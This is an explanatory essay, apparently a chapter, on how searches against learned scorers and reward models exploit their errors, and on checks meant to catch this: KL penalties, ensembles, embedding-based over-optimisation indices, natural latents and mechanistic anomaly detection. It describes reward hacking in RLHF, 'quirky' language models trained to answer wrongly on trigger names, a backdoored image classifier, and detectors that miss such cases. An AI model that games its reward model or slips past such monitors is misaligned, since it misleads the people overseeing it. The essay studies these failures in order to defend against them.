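Even a check that uses every feature can miss the effect of selection. Suppose each candidate has 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, and the score is a weighted sum of them, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. We draw 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest score. On average, it will be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in the direction of the score and ordinary in the other 9,999 directions.

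The squared distance from the centre averages 10,000 for ordinary candidates, with a standard deviation of 141. Selection adds about 10 to the average. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary candidates will flag 5.7% of winners. To get half the winners flagged, we would have to select each one from about 10^52 candidates.

How much harm this does depends on what the score consists of. Suppose it is the true value plus an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 points above average. Since value and error vary equally, each contributes about half of that. The winner's true value is about 2.3 points above average, higher than about 99% of candidates, but its score is also about 2.3 points too high.

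We can easily build a check that detects the shift. The difference between the average of 10,000 winners and the average of 10,000 ordinary candidates is a good estimate of the direction in which the winners moved. A detector that measures how far a new candidate lies in that direction has an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.52 for the squared distance. The critic of Yao and colleagues, which learns to distinguish a search's proposals from the training data, can use the same shift.

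However, the direction this detector finds is the direction of high scores, so rejecting candidates that lie far along it rejects the best ones along with the overrated ones. Even if we could observe value and error as separate features, we would see only that the winners had moved 2.3 standard deviations along each, and we couldn't tell from their positions which feature was the error. For that we need measurements of the true objective, or some prior knowledge of what it depends on.

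### What a limit on KL divergence allows

Developers of language models often limit how far the whole distribution of answers may move, instead of testing each answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the usual training objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π‖π₀).

Here r is a reward model, a scorer trained on people's preferences, and y is an answer to the prompt x. The language model in training is π, its starting version is π₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This limit avoids the difficulties with density because invertible changes of coordinates don't affect the KL divergence. Picking the best of n answers also shifts the distribution, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000.

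Suppose we limit a search in our space of 10,000 coordinates to a KL divergence of 6 nats. Shifting a standard Gaussian by a vector m produces a divergence of ‖m‖²/2 nats, so the search can shift it by √12, or about 3.5 units. It can shift every coordinate by 0.035 standard deviations or a single coordinate by 3.5, and both use the full 6 nats. A scorer will probably still work after the first shift, but the second may produce values in a relevant dimension that were very rare in its training data.

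A limit of 6 nats can still allow large shifts. If one fork in a thousand has six tines, and the search changes nothing else, it can raise the share of six-tined forks to 91% within that limit. If one in a million has six tines, the share can still reach 48%. Because the KL divergence is an average, it can also stay within the limit when a small number of cases are extreme. At 6 nats, 1% of all proposals could be of a kind that the original source produces about once in 10^263 attempts.

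Best-of-n selection is safer in this respect because it makes no candidate more than n times as likely as it was before. The scorer's mean squared error on winners is therefore at most n times its mean squared error on ordinary candidates, which a limit on KL divergence alone does not guarantee. In the example with equal value and error, where n is 1,000, it is only about 6 times as large.

The penalty also measures distance from π₀, which may not have produced the reward model's training examples. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these examples generally come from a different source. In their dialogue task, people compared answers written by a language model with 52 billion parameters, but the researchers then trained a different model.

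### Overlap in high dimensions

We need training examples that resemble a search's proposals to estimate how well a scorer does on those proposals. Statisticians need the same thing when they compare treated and untreated patients, and they call it *overlap*. One strict version requires that no object be more than R times as likely among the proposals as among the training examples.

This is very demanding in high dimensions. If the ratio never exceeds R, the KL divergence is at most log R. If the training data follow a standard Gaussian, the average proposal can then be at most √(2 log R) from the centre, however many coordinates there are. With R = 9, that is 2.1 standard deviations, or only 0.021 per coordinate if the shift is spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates. The proposals must match the training data almost exactly in most respects, though their average can differ by about 2 standard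 deviations in a single coordinate.

Conversely, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate adds up to a shift of 10 units, or 50 nats. The difference would be hard to see in a plot of any single feature, yet the two distributions barely overlap.

The usual remedy for a mismatch is to give more weight to the training examples that look most like the proposals. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, discuss this for protein design, where biologists look for sequences with properties beyond those of any known protein. They warn that the weights become more uneven as the two distributions move apart, so the scorer effectively learns from fewer examples. For a Gaussian shift with a KL divergence of 6 nats, the effective number of examples falls by a factor of e^12, for instance from a million to about six.

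That calculation assumes we know the weights, which are ratios of densities. Estimates of these ratios become less reliable as the distributions get further apart, especially for long protein sequences. It helps that designers can usually generate as many proposals as they like and train a classifier to distinguish them from the training examples. The classifier can learn which features separate the two groups and ignore the rest.

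Fannjiang and Listgarten also mention mapping proteins to features in which the shift is milder. This can help if the mapping discards only irrelevant differences. But in Johansson and colleagues' example of the square divided into quarters, two populations overlapped perfectly after a mapping discarded the one coordinate that determined the label.

### Uncertainty that grows with the search

We also can't know which proteins the search will propose until we have fitted the scorer, and if we then refit it to be accurate on those proteins, the search will propose others. Fannjiang and Listgarten call this *feedback covariate shift*. One way to deal with it is to move the search in small steps and refit the scorer after each one, with weights suited to the current proposals.

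Another option is to keep the scorer and report reliable intervals around its predictions. *Conformal prediction* tests each value that a new protein might have, and includes it in the interval if the protein and that value together would not look out of place among the training examples. In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues extended the method to feedback covariate shift, where the search uses the training data to pick the protein. Their intervals still contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

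A Bayesian model gives a protein the same interval however we found it. A conformal interval is wider if the protein came from a search that moved further from the training distribution. This is useful because the same protein could be a random draw or the top result of a long search.

The team tested the method on fluorescent proteins, using a parameter that controls how strongly the search favours high predictions. As they increased it, the average predicted brightness rose and the intervals widened. They could reach much higher predicted brightness for blue fluorescence than for red, with less added uncertainty. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest that noisier measurements of red fluorescence may explain this.

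The guarantee holds on average over repeated draws of training data and proposals, not for any particular protein. A guarantee for a particular protein would be impossible without strong assumptions about how sequence determines the property. The paper therefore recommends these intervals mainly for deciding how hard to search. The method is also reliable only where we know the ratio of densities or can estimate it well.

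### Climbing a pessimistic scorer

So far the search has only selected from random candidates. Many searches instead use gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a candidate in the direction that raises its score fastest. The conservative objective models of Trabucco and colleagues were an early attempt to make gradient ascent safe. They lower the scores of points reached by 50 such steps.

The 2021 tests covered seven design tasks, from DNA sequences to the weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its result was the true value of the best one, averaged over eight runs. On a task with 60 numbers describing the body of a four-legged robot, plain gradient ascent reached 0.293, while the best robot in the training data had 0.565. Using several scorers together raised the result to 0.445 when the search maximized their average score and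 0.479 when it maximized the lowest, but both were still below the best robot in the training data.

However, plain gradient ascent beat the best training example on five of the seven tasks, so a search without a check doesn't always fail. On a task with DNA sequences of only eight letters, it raised the value from 0.439 to 0.977. The pessimistic scorer had the best average over all tasks, at 0.985 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.852 for averaging several scorers and 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. According to Trabucco and colleagues, the pessimistic scorer was the only method that beat the best training example on every task.

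These results make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. They show only the best of 128 designs, but someone who can build only one would care about the typical result. For three of the tasks, the "true" value came from another trained model, so the best designs may have exploited errors in that model too.

The pessimism seems to work because training applies it where the search goes. The final search takes as many steps as the training did, so it stays roughly within the region that training covered. There is no separate check that could leave out a feature the scorer uses. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with enough pessimism and under assumptions about how quickly the functions can change, the average score of the points reached is no higher than their average true value.

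The method's degree of pessimism is still set by hand, through a limit on how far the average score of the points reached may exceed the average score of the training examples. The limit is 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for sequences. The method converts a sequence's letters to continuous log-probabilities so that it can take gradient steps, and this encoding affects where the steps lead.

### Reversion to a constant

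Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a neural network's predictions tend to approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input, such as the average training value when the network minimises squared error. If predictions instead became wild far from the training data, high scores would be easy to find there.

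They observed this on eight datasets of images and text, with several kinds of network and three training objectives. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data and took the classifier's average confidence, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it can separate them perfectly. For images, the classifier used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so this measure also depends on a representation.

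Their explanation is that the weights in the later layers respond mainly to the few directions in which the training examples vary. An unfamiliar input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, the constants it adds regardless of the input.

A network can become cautious on unfamiliar inputs without any explicit check. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each action, where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and declining to answer earned 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions approached these averages and the network declined to answer more often.

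This does not reliably protect a search, because a search does not pick candidates at random. A random candidate far from the data would get a mediocre score, since the average training value is lower than the best training values, and the search would pass it over. But when Kang and colleagues used images of digits that an algorithm had altered to mislead the network, the predictions were further from the constant than on ordinary digits, although the altered images were more unusual. The signals inside the network were also stronger, perhaps because the alterations had lined the images up with its weights.

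Another exception involved no optimisation. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to the constant when the photographs were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained random bright and dark pixels. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learnt to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, a search for the oldest-looking face could end up with a very noisy photograph.

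Scores revert to a constant only on average, and a search looks for the exceptions. For reward models trained on comparisons, the training data also don't determine which constant the scores should revert to, because adding the same amount to every score changes none of the comparisons.

### Reward models that share their errors

An ensemble, a group of scorers trained on the same data, gives a rough version of the disagreement measure w. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how well this works for language models, using the idea of underspecification from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues.

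They pretrained the same language model from scratch five times, then turned each copy into a reward model five times, using a different random seed each time. This gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest ones predicted people's preferences correctly 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

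The reward models agreed less when they were used to search for high-scoring outputs. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including on each other's mistakes. As a language model was trained against one of the reward models, the reward models agreed even less, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

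With the largest models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Combining five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared their pretraining and to 90% when they did not. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluating the results of reinforcement learning with a separate language model, not trained on those preferences, revealed more cases in which further training had made the answers worse.

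But the ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the dialogue task's preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. In the summary task, the summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

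These failures would also be hard to catch with most of the checks described so far. About one in twelve training answers was a list, so a test that looks at each answer separately would not flag a list as unusual. A KL penalty would also have little effect. If the starting model also wrote lists 8% of the time, the KL divergence from raising their share to 50% could be as low as 0.6 nats.

A test on batches of answers could easily detect the change. In 100 answers we would expect about 8 lists, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so 50 lists would be more than 15 standard deviations above the expected number. But someone has to think to count lists. Eisenstein and colleagues identified these changes by hand and wrote a text pattern to measure this one.

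They attribute the shared errors to outputs far from the training data, where all the ensemble members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is plausible for summaries twice the usual length. It explains the lists less well, since the reward models were trained on many lists. Perhaps the members had all learnt a slight preference for lists, which people don't share, and the search amplified it.

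Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a different remedy, reviews several versions that need less, including one that puts multiple linear heads on a single shared network. Adding heads can reveal uncertainty about how to use the shared embedding, but not about information the embedding has lost.

### Watching an embedding for over-optimised answers

A different approach is to watch for signs that the search has gone too far and then stop it. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model with an embedding that should contain only what matters for people's preferences. If X stands for the answers, S for their embeddings and Y for which answer people preferred, the training objective is

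maximise I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y).

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards embeddings that predict the preference, and the second penalises whatever else they reveal about the answers. β sets the balance between the two terms.

They then trained language models with reinforcement learning and asked GPT-4 to identify over-optimised answers, such as excessively cautious, off-topic or repetitive ones. Most of these answers lay far from the starting model's answers in the new embedding. In the embeddings of ordinary reward models, outliers and over-optimised answers were only weakly connected.

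An embedding designed to discard information can make a better check because a search moves mostly along features that raise the score, and a good bottleneck keeps those features. The earlier calculation shows why fewer dimensions can help. Selecting the best of 1,000 adds about 10 to the squared distance, which is negligible next to a standard deviation of 141. If the embedding had only ten coordinates and still included the direction of the score, the standard deviation would be 4.5, and the same shift would be more than two standard deviations.

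Miao and colleagues track the problem during training by grouping the language model's answers into clusters in the embedding. For each cluster, they multiply the distance from its centre to the starting model's nearest answer by the number of answers in the cluster, then add up the results to get an index. When they trained a dialogue model against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, but it stayed much lower throughout training with their own reward model.

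The index may be low because training produced fewer bad answers, or because it produced bad answers that the embedding couldn't distinguish from good ones. The second is possible because the scorer and the check now used the same embedding. Separate comparisons support the first explanation. On one dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with the new reward model in 54.5% of cases and answers from the model trained with the ordinary one in 12%, and the rest were ties. However, GPT-4 identified over-optimised answers by checking for known kinds of failure, so both GPT-4 and the index could have missed an unfamiliar kind.

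The index would also miss familiar kinds of answers becoming too common, as in the spread of lists. If the starting model already wrote some lists, a growing cluster of them would still be close to one of its answers, so dᵢ would stay small.

The largest models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and Miao and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), keeps the same trade-off between predicting preferences and discarding everything else. What gets discarded therefore depends on the preference data. If people never compared answers that differed in some important way, the bottleneck treats that difference as irrelevant, and a check in its embedding can't detect it.

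## Ways of choosing the representation, and what each assumes

Miao and colleagues used people's preferences to choose which features their check would keep. Other methods use a larger dataset, agreement between models, the scorer's inner workings or new measurements. Each method assumes something that the scorer's training examples can't confirm.

### Features learned from broad data

The most common choice is an embedding from a large model pretrained on far more varied data than the scorer's own. A few thousand factory photographs may never show a fork with six tines, but 400 million pictures from the internet probably include some. This choice assumes that the broad data vary in every relevant dimension and that the pretraining objective encouraged the network to encode that variation. CLIP, a popular model of this kind, learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, and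 a caption like "a fork on a table" does little to make it encode the number of tines.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested whether having similar images in the pretraining data is enough for a model to do well on new ones. They fine-tuned CLIP on several kinds of picture, such as sketches and product photos, then tested it on a kind missing from the fine-tuning data, such as pictures from wildlife cameras. For each test image, they looked up the most similar image in a pretraining collection of 400 million. The similarity between the two images predicted accuracy only weakly.

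How well CLIP had already learnt the image was a much better predictor. They measured this before fine-tuning, as the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of its correct label, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a car". They discarded images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those scoring above 0.4, which often had the label written in the picture. They divided the rest at 0.21. The table shows average accuracy over five datasets.

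| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on the test kind of picture as well | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Some of the poorly aligned images are harder, since even the model in the last row did worse on them. But CLIPood trailed that model by 6 points on the well-aligned images and by 19 on the poorly aligned ones. On poorly aligned wildlife pictures it trailed by 63 points, so those pictures contained information that CLIPood did not use. This result follows partly from how alignment is scored, because a low score is nearly the same thing as CLIP matching the picture to the wrong label. Fine-tuning could have corrected these mismatches but mostly didn't.

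A cautious search can't use this score, because calculating it requires the correct label, and for a new candidate that means knowing the true objective. The similarity to pretraining images needs no label, but it was the weak predictor. Engineers can instead test an embedding before the search. If they suspect that tine count matters, they can photograph a few hundred forks with different numbers of tines and check whether a simple classifier can predict the count from the embedding. This test only covers dimensions somebody has thought of, and even with the largest DINOv2 model, the linear oracle described earlier couldn't distinguish some outliers.

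### Several representations, each with a veto

A search could also use several representations and reject any candidate that is unusual in at least one of them. One embedding may keep a feature that another drops, so this only requires that each relevant dimension be preserved in at least one representation.

Adding checks increases false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks rejects 5% of ordinary candidates, together they reject 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To bring the total back to 5%, each check may reject only 0.26%, which makes it less sensitive. Suppose ordinary candidates' scores on each check follow a standard normal distribution, and a bad candidate's score on one check is shifted up by 3 standard deviations. Used alone with a 5% threshold, that check catches 91% of such candidates. With the total false alarm rate held at 5%, it catches 58% as one of 20 checks and 8% as one of 10,000.

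Overlapping checks cause fewer false alarms but also add less. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors on several datasets and at several layers of two language models. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. It correlated at 0.99 with the AUROC of a count of active features that had never been active on trusted examples. All three detectors start from the same activations and apparently draw much the same distinctions, although the correlations show only that they tended to do well on the same datasets, and they could still have missed different inputs.

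Detectors that used estimates of how much each part of the network contributed to the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. In some cases they did modestly better than chance where the activations were useless, but combining the two kinds of detector didn't improve results. Johnston and colleagues describe merging the two sets of features, so giving each detector a veto might have worked better.

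The bigger problem is that the list of representations has no natural end. Unless a candidate is an exact copy of a training example, some feature distinguishes it from every training example, and Watanabe's theorem gives no reason to exclude that feature. If a candidate had to be in-distribution under every possible representation, the search could return only training examples.

One approach is to use only representations that someone can justify, and to set a single threshold on the highest of their scores so that 5% of held-out examples exceed it. This accounts for any overlap between the checks and limits false alarms on ordinary candidates. But someone still has to list the representations, and the search can still exploit anything the list leaves out.

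### Concepts that different learners share

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners in the same world will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If they do, we may not have to choose the representation ourselves, and those concepts would be a less arbitrary set of features than most.

The most developed mathematical version uses *natural latents*. A latent is a quantity that a model infers rather than observes. Divide a system into parts X₁, …, Xₙ. A latent Λ is natural over these parts if it meets two conditions:

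1. The parts are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
2. One can recover Λ from the remaining parts when any one part is dropped.

In practice both conditions hold only approximately. The post *calculating natural latents via resampling* illustrates the second with a biased die, where 999 rolls give nearly as much information about the bias as 1,000. The rolls are also independent given the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent over the rolls. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a stricter second condition, under which any single part is enough. Its example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which we can estimate from any reasonably large chunk of the gas.

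Suppose one latent, Λ, meets the first condition and another, Λ′, meets the second. Then Λ′ is a function of Λ. When Λ is fixed, the parts vary independently, and changing X₁ alone can't change Λ′, because we can calculate Λ′ without X₁. The same is true of every other part, so Λ′ is constant for a fixed Λ. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other, even if two learners arrived at them separately.

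Wentworth and Lorell prove that this still holds when there are small errors. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

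They also prove a converse. Suppose two learners make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that makes the parts independent. The first learner's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's only if the first's is natural. This is because the second learner might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent, so the first learner's latent has to be recoverable from either part alone.

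These theorems concern translation between learners and don't prove that learners will find natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive arguments that they will. A learner that can carry little information from one part to another should keep the natural latent, because it is the least information that accounts for how the parts are related. A learner that must handle faulty inputs should favour quantities it can recover from many places. If both arguments hold, we could train several models separately and measure novelty in the features they share.

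### Whether networks converge

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises as the claim that, as models grow and improve, their representations converge on one that reflects the statistical structure of the world. This convergence would occur across architectures, tasks and types of data.

How strong the evidence looks depends on how one measures similarity. One can count how many of an input's nearest neighbours in one network are also its nearest neighbours in another. One can also compare the whole layout, for example with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which is 1 if all the pairwise similarities are the same up to a change of scale.

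Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, dispute part of the evidence. According to a summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. One reason is that researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs between them, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If chance similarities were independent and normally distributed, the best match would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the 12-layer networks and 3.5 for the 48-layer ones.

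Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. After the correction, the tendency of larger models to have more similar overall layouts largely disappeared. Agreement about which points were neighbours still grew with model size, but the distances to those neighbours did not show the same agreement.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in overall layout, so convergence of the whole layout remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 against 0.612), so similar architectures account for some of the similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026)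 calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus about what the models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the convergence.

A novelty test needs more than agreement between networks about which inputs are neighbours. Even a very strange candidate has a nearest neighbour, so the test also needs a distance and a threshold, and Gröger and colleagues found less agreement about distances. Networks that agree on ordinary inputs may still disagree on inputs found by a search. For instance, other networks usually couldn't recognise one network's late-layer metamers. Networks trained on similar data may also share the same gaps, just as the reward models in an ensemble all gave lists higher scores.

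### Natural for prediction, or relevant to the objective?

Even if convergence were real and complete, the shared features could still omit something the objective depends on. For example, a wing might have a hairline crack beside one rivet. If we divide the wing into sections, only one section contains any trace of the crack, so we can't recover it once that section is dropped. No natural latent over the sections includes the crack, although it may determine whether the wing breaks.

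We could instead take the state of the whole wing on successive days as the parts. The crack persists, so it shows up every day and belongs to the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general case of this, in which a system's early and late states share whatever the system conserves. But a scratch in the paint also persists, so the latent includes both, and we have no new reason to care about one more than the other.

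A natural latent also depends on the distribution. Suppose the parts are several photographs of the same fork from the factory that allows 7 mm of width per tine, and the factory's forks differ only in size. One can recover both the number of tines and the width from any photograph. Each determines the other, so both are natural latents, as the theorem allows. But the six-tined fork from the search is only as wide as a four-tined one, so its width no longer gives the right number of tines. The theorem guarantees translation between the two latents only for forks from the factory.

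The post *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* gives a partial reply. It shows that if a latent over a mixture of several distributions on the same variables stays natural as the proportions change, it is approximately natural in each distribution separately. If a second factory allowed 5 mm per tine, neither tine count nor width alone would make the photographs independent, so a natural latent would have to include both. This works for differences that already occur between our sources of data, but a search can produce a difference that no source contains.

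### The same output for the usual reason

One could ask whether the model arrives at its output in a familiar way, rather than whether the candidate looks familiar. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.

In his example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In all the training cases where the diamond appears safe, it really is safe. The first step is to explain, in terms of the model's weights, why the model so often predicts a picture of an undisturbed diamond. Roughly, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan after which the diamond appears safe, one then checks whether the same explanation accounts for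 the prediction. If a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake, the explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, even though the picture is the same.

Unlike the other novelty tests, this one can accept an odd-looking input and reject an ordinary-looking one. It would accept a photo of a wooden fork taken through a glass table if the scorer counted the tines in the usual way. It assumes that bad outputs come from different mechanisms than good ones.

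This assumption can be wrong for a scorer that extrapolates badly. The narrow fork with 20 tines got its high score because the scorer adds the same number of peas for each tine, exactly as it does for every training example, so even a perfect test of mechanism would not flag that fork. The proposal is better suited to cases like the diamond, where the model has learnt how the world works and the danger is that it correctly predicts a misleading picture.

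Even there, someone has to decide which mechanisms count as normal. ARC uses a deliberately strict test. If ε is an upper limit on how often bad mechanisms were at work in training, then any set of mechanisms that explains at least a share 1 − ε of the training cases might be the complete set of good ones. The test rejects a candidate if at least one such set fails to explain it. Suppose 100 harmless mechanisms each account for 1% of the training cases and ε is also 1%. Any 99 of them explain 99% of the cases, so a candidate that relies on just one mechanism is always rejected, because some set leaves that mechanism out. Making ε smaller fixes this, but requires cleaner training data.

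Christiano himself raises a more serious objection. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, that is the usual reason it stayed safe. A plan that stops a thief keeps the diamond safe for a new reason, so the test may flag this plan as readily as a faked video. A search for new solutions would run into this problem constantly.

His suggested reply uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, or when a clever defence stops the thief, both sensors give the right reading because the diamond is there. When a thief fakes both readings, they agree for a different reason. One could therefore accept new causes of the readings as long as they work by keeping the diamond safe, since the diamond's safety is the step that the explanations of the two readings normally share. ARC considered this plausible for simple kinds of explanation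 but had mostly put it aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

### Tests on language models

Johnston and colleagues tested simpler stand-ins for the idea. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 names similar to "Bob". Most of the detectors learnt what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The detectors then had to flag the Bob-like cases among hard questions with other names. The researchers used many names because, in an earlier version with only one name of each kind, a detector could do well just by detecting that "Alice" was missing.

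The table gives the average AUROC over detectors for some of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On addition, the best detector for each model scored 1.000. On city populations, the best detector for Llama scored only 0.581, although Llama had learnt to answer differently for the two kinds of name. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The more capable model was harder to monitor, but with only two models this may be a coincidence.

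The high scores don't prove that the detectors were detecting the faulty reasoning, because most did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer. They may have been responding to the model's use of a different rule, or just to a different kind of name in the prompt. Most of the detectors were ordinary outlier tests on activations, including the Mahalanobis distance, rather than tests of an explanation.

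*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) comes closer to comparing mechanisms. It makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how the loss changes on each input. If the network handles a new input the same way it handles trusted examples, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. The test case was an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a checkerboard pattern. On a two-dimensional map of the correlations, the backdoored pictures were separate from the clean ones. This is encouraging, but an attacker had planted the rule, and the mechanisms in an ordinary scorer may be much less distinct.

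ARC's original proposal has not been tested. In a later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models perform well.

### Asking about the doubtful cases

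All these proposals try to work without new measurements. If measurements are possible, the search can look for candidates on which plausible representations disagree, and somebody can measure those. Taylor et al. call the underlying problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. The system should detect when its training data leave an answer undetermined, and request the missing information. Stuart Armstrong's *concept extrapolation* has a similar aim. *CoinRun* (2023) describes it as safely extending the concepts an agent has learnt in training to new environments.

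In one video game, an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that agents trained on games like this failed when the environment changed slightly, and that more varied training levels reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also recommends more varied data, and notes that we can't predict which of two equally successful goals an agent will learn.

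Asking can take much less effort than collecting varied data at random. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, random sampling takes 1,000 levels on average to find such a level. A method that has already identified both goals can build one and ask once. One way to identify both is *diversification*, which trains several models and then chooses between them. *CoinRun* reports that a method of this kind, called ACE, solved the problem in the game. ACE is proprietary and the claim comes from its developers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

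The number of questions depends mostly on which objectives we consider possible. Suppose objects have 20 yes-or-no features, and every training example has either all of them or none. Suppose also that we can build any combination of features and measure exactly.

| What the objective might be | Further measurements needed |
|---|---|
| Any one of the 20 features | At most 5 |
| A weighted sum of the features | 19 |
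| A weighted sum that includes interactions between pairs | 209 |
| Any function of the features | 1,048,574 |

The first row is low because each measurement can rule out about half of the remaining features. Noise increases the number of trials needed. If the doubtful fork picks up either 12 or 16 peas on average, and single trials vary with a standard deviation of 4, it takes about 16 trials to reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion to 2%.

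A search doesn't need to measure every doubtful candidate, which would take 50,000 measurements if 5% of a million candidates were doubtful. It can measure a doubtful candidate only when that candidate has the highest score, then refit the scorer and continue. If the measurements are exact, the eluder dimension limits how many of them this procedure can require. The limit is d for linear functions of d features, but almost one per molecule when exactly one molecule binds.

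The weakness is that nobody measures a candidate when all the representations agree on it, such as a six-tined fork when none of them records the number of tines. Measuring a random sample of the winners as well partly fixes this. If 300 random winners are all as good as their scores, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the winners from that search are overrated. But the next search may produce a different kind of winner and need a new sample.

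The answers also depend on what the person answering can observe. In Yudkowsky's burrito example, people need a chemical test rather than more photographs, and someone has to think of ordering it.
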